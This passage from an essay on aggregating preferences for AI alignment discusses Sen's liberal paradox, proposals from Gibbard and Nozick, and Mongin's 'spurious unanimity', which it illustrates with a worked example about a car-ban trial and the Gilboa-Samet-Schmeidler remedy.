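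The strong Pareto rule avoids the cycle because it gives no one a private sphere. It keeps only the unanimous comparison, so the prude can block any ranking of "the lewd person reads it" above "nobody reads it". A chatbot's developer would face the same problem if one group objected to what the chatbot says in private to members of another group.

Sen thought that society should sometimes override a unanimous preference, since the prude's preference is partly about someone else's reading. A developer following this advice would have to judge which preferences are meddlesome. Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive their rights. The prude and the lewd person might then agree that the prude will read the book, which both prefer to the lewd person reading it, though each would be tempted to break the agreement afterwards. Robert Nozick proposed treating rights as limits on what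 society may decide, so that social choice applies only to what remains. Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment is closest to Nozick's proposal where it leaves product design to operators.

### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin identified another problem, which he called spurious unanimity. Suppose the city considers banning cars for a trial year. Supporters of a permanent ban are 90% sure the trial will succeed and make the ban permanent. Opponents are 90% sure it will fail and end the idea for good. Each side values its preferred final outcome at 10, the other side's at 0, and having no trial at 6. Both expect a utility of 9 from the trial, so they unanimously support it.

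The two sides agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the trial's chance of success. If the true chance is p, the trial is worth 10p to supporters and 10(1 − p) to opponents. That totals 10, compared with 12 for no trial, so the trial cannot be better for both sides. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, it is worse for both.

Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails without this assumption. In the example, a society that uses its own estimate of p and gives both sides positive weight may have to reject a trial that both sides want.

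As a remedy, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society be required to respect unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under their conditions, society's utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual beliefs. If the two sides' beliefs had equal weight, p would be 0.5 and society would reject the trial.

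One argument for letting the trial go ahead anyway is that people with opposite beliefs make bets and trade shares every day, and few would want an AI system to stop them because one side must be mistaken. But both sides of a bet usually know that the other disagrees, whereas the two groups here might change their minds if they learned why the other supports the trial. Acting on what people would want if they knew more, as Yudkowsky proposes, would also remove this kind of agreement. A simpler precaution is to ask groups what they expect to happen as well as what they prefer, since a vote for the trial looks the same whichever outcome the voter expects.
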